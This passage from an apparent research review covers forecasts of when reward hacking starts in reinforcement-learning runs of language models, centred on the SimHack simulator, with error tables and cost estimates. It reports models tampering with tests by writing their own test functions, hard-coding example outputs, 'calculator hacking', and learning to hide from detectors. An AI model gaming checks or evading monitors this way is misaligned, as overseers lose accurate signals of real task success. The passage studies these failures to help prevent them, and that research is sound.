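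The second assumption can also fail. Developers often change the prompts during training, for instance by putting harder problems later, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when later queries differ from the test queries. If a run repeats a fixed pool of prompts, such as the 992 problems Deng and colleagues used, a developer can test every prompt before training and has no unseen ones to predict. The method could be more useful for estimating whether the initial model is likely to find an exploit at all when a run has too many prompts to test.

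Measuring p can also be a problem. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to one specific harmful text, which takes only a single pass through the network to compute. EleutherAI similarly used the probability of example exploits placed straight after the prompt, but ranking the emerging exploits by the trend in this probability did no better than guessing.

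Forecasts of reward hacking can be far off even when the model has finished training. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI, 2026) had unreleased models answer real ChatGPT conversations and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior with the rates after release. The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had emerged with GPT-5.1. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test environment and the live product, including how tools behaved, and much less to changes in what users asked. A pilot run that uses a simplified copy of the full run's tools or tests could give a wrong forecast for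 the same reason.

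## Can the onset be simulated from other training runs?

A pilot run contains no information about an exploit that the model never sampled, but a developer may be able to learn about it from other runs in which it took over. The exploit may spread in much the same way when the developer trains a larger model on the same problems. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, on this idea. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast the onset in runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with different prompt orders and settings. The forecasts required sampling from the larger model but not training it.

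### What the simulator keeps track of

SimHack is a table with one row for each training prompt and contains no language model. Each row holds the probabilities that the current policy solves the prompt, hacks it, or does neither. To set the starting probabilities, Deng and colleagues had the initial model answer each of 992 programming problems 1,024 times and labeled the answers.

A simulated step then imitates a GRPO step. The recipe determines which prompts are used and how many answers each one gets. The simulator samples a label for each answer from the prompt's row, normalizes the rewards within each prompt's group, and uses the result to update the table. This update also changes the rows of prompts that were not used in that step.

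The adjustments apply to log-odds. For each prompt, let Δ be the amount by which training has so far shifted the logarithm of p(hack)/p(neither). A separate Δ does the same for correct answers. One step changes each Δ by

A·Δ + b.

The additive effect b lets a hack on one prompt make hacks on other prompts more likely. The multiplicative effect A speeds up or slows down a shift that has already begun. Both depend on the answers the simulator has just drawn.

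The main difficulty is the number of effects to estimate. Solving or hacking any of the 992 prompts could affect solving or hacking any other, which makes 1,984 × 1,984, or about 3.9 million, possible additive effects. Each prompt appears only about 40 times in ten runs of average length. Deng and colleagues therefore gave every combination of prompt and behavior two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences others and one for how others influence it. To get the effect of one combination on another, they multiplied the first list of the one by the second list of the other, entry by entry, and added up the products. They tuned these numbers until the table's probabilities matched, as closely as possible, the shares of correct and hacking answers at every step of the reference runs.

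### One update by hand

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the rewards. There are two prompts, A and B, and a step that trains only on A. The policy currently solves A 20% of the time and hacks it 4% of the time. It solves B 10% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time.

Suppose the simulator draws 3 correct answers to A, 1 hack and 12 others. If all sixteen compile, the correct answers and the hack score 3.5 each and the others score 0.5. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.30, so the hack and each correct answer get the same normalized reward, (3.5 − 1.25)/1.30 = 1.73.

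At this point the simulator averages over the four successes and leaves out the twelve others. The three correct answers contribute 3 × 1.73/4 = 1.30 and the hack contributes 1.73/4 = 0.43.

Suppose the fit shows that each unit of signal from correct answers to A adds 0.10 to the log-odds of solving A and 0.05 to the log-odds of solving B. Each unit from hacks on A adds 1.0 to the log-odds of hacking A and 0.8 to the log-odds of hacking B, since the same trick works on both. Earlier steps have raised the log-odds of hacking by 1.0 on both prompts, and the multiplicative effect adds 10% of that, or 0.10. The log-odds of hacking then rise by 0.10 + 0.43 = 0.53 on A and by 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 on B. The log-odds of solving rise by 0.13 on A and 0.065 on B.

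To get back to probabilities, we multiply each one except "neither" by e raised to its change, then rescale all three to add up to 100%. For A, the values 20, 4 and 76 become 22.8, 6.8 and 76 before rescaling, which add up to 105.6.

| | Solved, before | Solved, after | Hacked, before | Hacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 20% | 21.6% | 4% | 6.5% |
| Prompt B | 10% | 10.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

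The step raised the hack rate on B by half without training on B. The additive push toward hacking would have been zero on both prompts if the sixteen answers to A had contained no hack, which happens in 52% of draws at a hack rate of 4%. Two simulations of the same recipe therefore diverge quickly. Deng and colleagues simulate each recipe 100 times and record the step at which half of the answers are hacks, which gives a distribution of onsets. Their full version also smooths the changes over successive steps and scales them by the learning rate.

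### Forecasts for eight recipes

Deng and colleagues have 325 real runs, of which 305 contain the run_tests() loophole used in the main test and 20 contain the loophole with visible examples. All ten reference runs use the same recipe. The targets are the eight recipes that the researchers also used to train the larger model, ten times each.

Deng and colleagues count an answer as a hack if it defines a harmful test function, such as one that accepts a placeholder solution, even when the attempt fails or the solution is correct. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier experiment with the same loophole and nearly the same settings, counts only answers that pass their own tests and fail the real ones. At the end of its runs, about 14% of answers solved the problem and still supplied their own test function. Deng and colleagues would label many of these as hacks, so the onset they report marks widespread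 tampering with the tests, which can happen before gold reward has fallen much.

The table compares SimHack's average error with the error from using five real runs of a recipe to predict the other five, both as a percentage of the observed median onset.

| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random order, first version | 13.3 | 16.9 |
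| Random order, second version | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Most-hacked prompts first | 7.9 | 27.4 |
| Most-hacked prompts last | 18.1 | 44.5 |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 32 answers per prompt | 19.3 | 40.3 |
| 64 answers per prompt | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Average | 11.3 | 23.5 |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better than the five real runs did. The rank correlation between predicted and observed medians was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the real runs, where 1 means that the predicted and observed medians put the recipes in the same order.

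The second random order is the one used in the reference runs, so that target differs from them only in model size. SimHack predicted it no better than the target with the other random order, which suggests that changing the prompt order reduces the forecast's accuracy only slightly. The transfer between model sizes is more surprising, because Khalifa and colleagues found that small models were poor predictors of whether larger ones would exploit a test. Deng and colleagues had an easier task, because they measured the larger model's starting rates directly and already knew that both sizes learn this exploit.

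### A recipe that scored zero for both methods

The errors for the lower learning rate are probably zero only because none of its ten runs reached onset, so all of them were recorded at their final step. Deng and colleagues also forecast the 20th percentile, and the errors there are exactly zero too, which supports this explanation. If even one run had reached onset, the two halves of some split would almost certainly have disagreed.

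These runs may have stayed clean because their learning rate was 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007, so the same shift in log-odds should take a little over twice as many steps. In *Steering RL Training*, exploits outnumbered correct answers after 80 to 100 steps at the usual rate, which would become roughly 190 to 230 steps at the lower one. Deng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs lasted 193 steps on average, so the runs at the lower rate may have ended shortly before onset. SimHack correctly predicted that they would stay clean that long, but nobody knows whether it would have predicted the onset correctly.

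Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. If both methods always ranked it last, removing it also lowers their rank correlations to about 0.78 and 0.50, respectively. SimHack still does better, though only seven recipes remain.

### How random the onset is

If onsets are roughly normally distributed, an average error of 26.9% between two sets of five runs implies that the onset step of a single run has a standard deviation of about 45% of the typical onset. If the typical onset is step 120, about a third of runs would start exploiting the reward before step 66 or after step 174.

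The hand calculation suggests that this randomness comes from how many hacks a run draws early in training. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model hacks so rarely that, with 256 answers per step, a hack appears only about once every four steps. Each early hack raises the hack rate on many prompts at once, so a run that draws three in its first few steps gets a higher hack rate than other runs and probably stays ahead of them.

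Simulations take much less compute than real runs, so a simulator can average out this kind of luck over 100 simulations and forecast better than five real runs. But the runs used to check the forecast are noisy too. Under the same normal assumption, a forecaster who knew each recipe's true median would still miss the median of five new runs by about 19% on average. SimHack's error of 12.9% is lower than that, so its accuracy must be partly luck.

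Chance is one possible explanation, since there are only seven recipes with ten runs each. Another is the error formula, which divides by the observed median, so a forecast of twice the median has an error of 100% but a forecast of half the median has an error of only 50%. If a few runs in each recipe start exploiting the reward very late, this makes the five-run forecasts look worse than a simulator that tends to predict too early an onset. SimHack's error would probably be larger than 11.3% on further runs of the same recipes.

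A cautious developer worries most about an unusually early onset, so the 20th percentile matters more than the median. SimHack's forecasts of this percentile were hardly better than those from the real runs. Deng and colleagues scored the forecasts with a loss of 0.8 for each percentage point a forecast is too late and 0.2 for each point it is too early. SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, against 8.3% for the five real runs, and it had the lower loss on four of the seven informative recipes. With 32 answers per prompt, however, its loss was 14.4%, against 3.8% for the real runs. That loss means the forecast was about 18% too late or 72% too early. Too late is much more plausible given the errors in the medians, so a developer who trusted the forecast would probably have trained too long.

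### Why the starting hack rate isn't enough

The words Prime Intellect planted took over sooner when their baseline rates were higher, but in Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a policy with a higher initial hack rate could take much longer to reach onset.

The runs with visible examples show how the initial rate can mislead. An answer can pass the examples and fail every other test either because it is a poor attempt at the problem or because it hard-codes the example outputs. At first, poor attempts were much more common than the clear hard-coding that later took over, so an initial rate that counted both would mostly have measured poor attempts.

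Deng and colleagues used the fitted additive effects to look for prompts where a hack most increases hacking on other prompts. The top-ranked prompt is a counting problem about coloring a grid, for which the model's program returns stored answers for the three example inputs and 0 for all others. The programs shown for the next two prompts look more like low-effort wrong answers. One returns its input, with a special case for 1. Training without the top-ranked prompts would test the ranking directly.

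### How the order and difficulty of prompts move the onset

Deng and colleagues suggest that hacking starts early when the easiest problems come first because hacks face less competition once correct answers become scarce. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) separately support the idea that correct answers hold hacking back. They used the same loophole but added easier problems, so that the initial model solved 49% of the training set instead of 20%. Hacking then took over in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and about 70 steps later on average.

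Wong and colleagues also extended training on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps, and the hack rate after training barely changed. Most runs that were clean at step 400 therefore seem to have stayed clean for another 400 steps. Evidence about what happens when a clean run continues is rare, and this result suggests that some recipes prevent an onset, or delay it far beyond the usual range, even when the loophole stays open.

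The oscillator equation of Ghosh and colleagues can't explain why more answers per prompt can bring earlier onset. In that equation, increasing the number of answers per prompt only reduces the random fluctuations around the average path, with variance inversely proportional to the number of answers. The equation also describes a policy only by its average reward. A policy that solves 30% of problems honestly has the same average reward as one that solves 20% honestly and hacks 10%, so the equation treats them as the same state, although the second is much closer to onset. SimHack gives the two policies different tables.

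### Choosing a prompt order by simulation

Once fitted, SimHack can simulate many prompt orders on an ordinary processor. Deng and colleagues designed new orders by hand and chose four that SimHack predicted would delay hacking. They then trained real models with these four and with four ordinary orders. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the chosen orders. This may understate the delay, because any run that never hacked is counted as if hacking began at its final step.

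The extra training improved the models only slightly. Deng and colleagues measured how often each model solved problems without hacking before its onset, and the rate was 4.7% higher in relative terms for the models with the chosen orders (for example, 31.4% instead of 30%).

Across the eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79, but four of the eight had been chosen partly because SimHack predicted late onsets for them. A simulator that could only separate these four from the ordinary orders, and ranked each group of four at random, would score about 0.76 on average. The result therefore shows that SimHack can find orders that delay hacking, but adds little evidence that it can rank similar recipes, such as two promising orders.

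### What the forecasts cost

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. The simulations take almost no compute, so SimHack takes less compute than training the larger model once with each recipe if a developer has at least three recipes to compare.

These figures leave out the 1,024 answers to each prompt that supply the starting values for the larger model. They total about a million answers, roughly as many as 20 of its training runs generate. Deng and colleagues say this sampling is done only once but don't report how much compute it took. It would take about 100 GPU-hours if writing answers uses a tenth of a training run's compute, and about 500 if it uses half.

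At the higher estimate, forecasting one recipe would cost more than twice as much as five real runs of it. Forecasting all eight recipes with SimHack would still cost only about a third as much as five real runs of each. A smaller sample might be enough, since Deng and colleagues used 256 answers per prompt for the other loophole, but the rarity of hacks limits how small the sample can be. If 0.09% of the initial answers are hacks, at least 40% of prompts would show none in 1,024 answers, and the simulator has to start those prompts from a small made-up probability.

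### What the reference runs must already contain

SimHack can't extrapolate from a pilot run without hacks. A hack affects the table only when the simulator draws one, and Deng and colleagues estimated the size of that effect from runs in which the model hacked. Reference runs without hacks would not determine the effect sizes, so the forecast would depend on their values before fitting. No experiment fitted the simulator only to the steps before hacking spread and then checked the forecast against the rest of the run, which a developer with a short pilot would need.

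The reference runs must also use the same prompts as the run being forecast. SimHack fits separate numbers for each prompt, so it has none for a problem that the reference runs didn't include. The forecasts for the 4-billion-parameter model were for runs that reordered the same 992 problems or changed how many answers each received. A developer whose full run adds new problems, as longer runs often do, would have to extend the method.

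Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator separately for each loophole. For the one with visible examples, they used five runs of the small model to forecast five runs of the large one. They did not test whether a simulator fitted to one loophole could forecast the other, so there is no evidence that it could forecast an exploit that no reference run contained.

If the detector misses an exploit and the answer fails the real tests, the answer gets the label "neither", and the simulator treats it as having no influence on the rest of the table. The real model would earn full reward for the exploit and use it more often, while the simulated model would not start exploiting.

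Deng and colleagues give two reasons why a developer who already has a detector, the real tests and several runs full of hacks might not simply close the loophole. Repairs get harder as training environments become more complex, and models trained against a detector can learn to hide from it. SimHack is meant for developers who can recognize an exploit but can't remove it, and who want to choose among recipes. The 325 runs were short, averaging 232 steps, and the longest in the visible-examples suite lasted 400, so it is unknown whether the simulated dynamics hold for thousands of steps.

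No other group appears to have replicated or criticized SimHack yet. Deng and colleagues plan to release their dataset, which would let others check the forecasts without repeating the training runs.

### Forecasting with a language model that has read about other runs

The closest alternative, forecasting with a language model, also uses knowledge of past runs but needs no fitted simulator. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models the first 20% of a training curve, along with the run's settings, a description and excerpts from its code, and asked them to predict the rest. They collected 682 real runs and scored each forecast so that repeating the last observed value earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 1. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. Without the description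 and code, Claude's score fell to 0.33.

The models could also use information about changes that the curve did not yet show. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model with and without a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the run. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run with the lower loss at the 20% mark was right only 46% of the time. Adding the full curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%.

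A language model might likewise spot a loophole in an environment's code and estimate when training would find it, but Zhao and colleagues did not study reward hacking. Their results on predicting other training failures are discouraging. When 2% of the training budget remained before the failure, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 10% remaining, the figure was between 61% and 67%. If the developer accepted one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures in advance.
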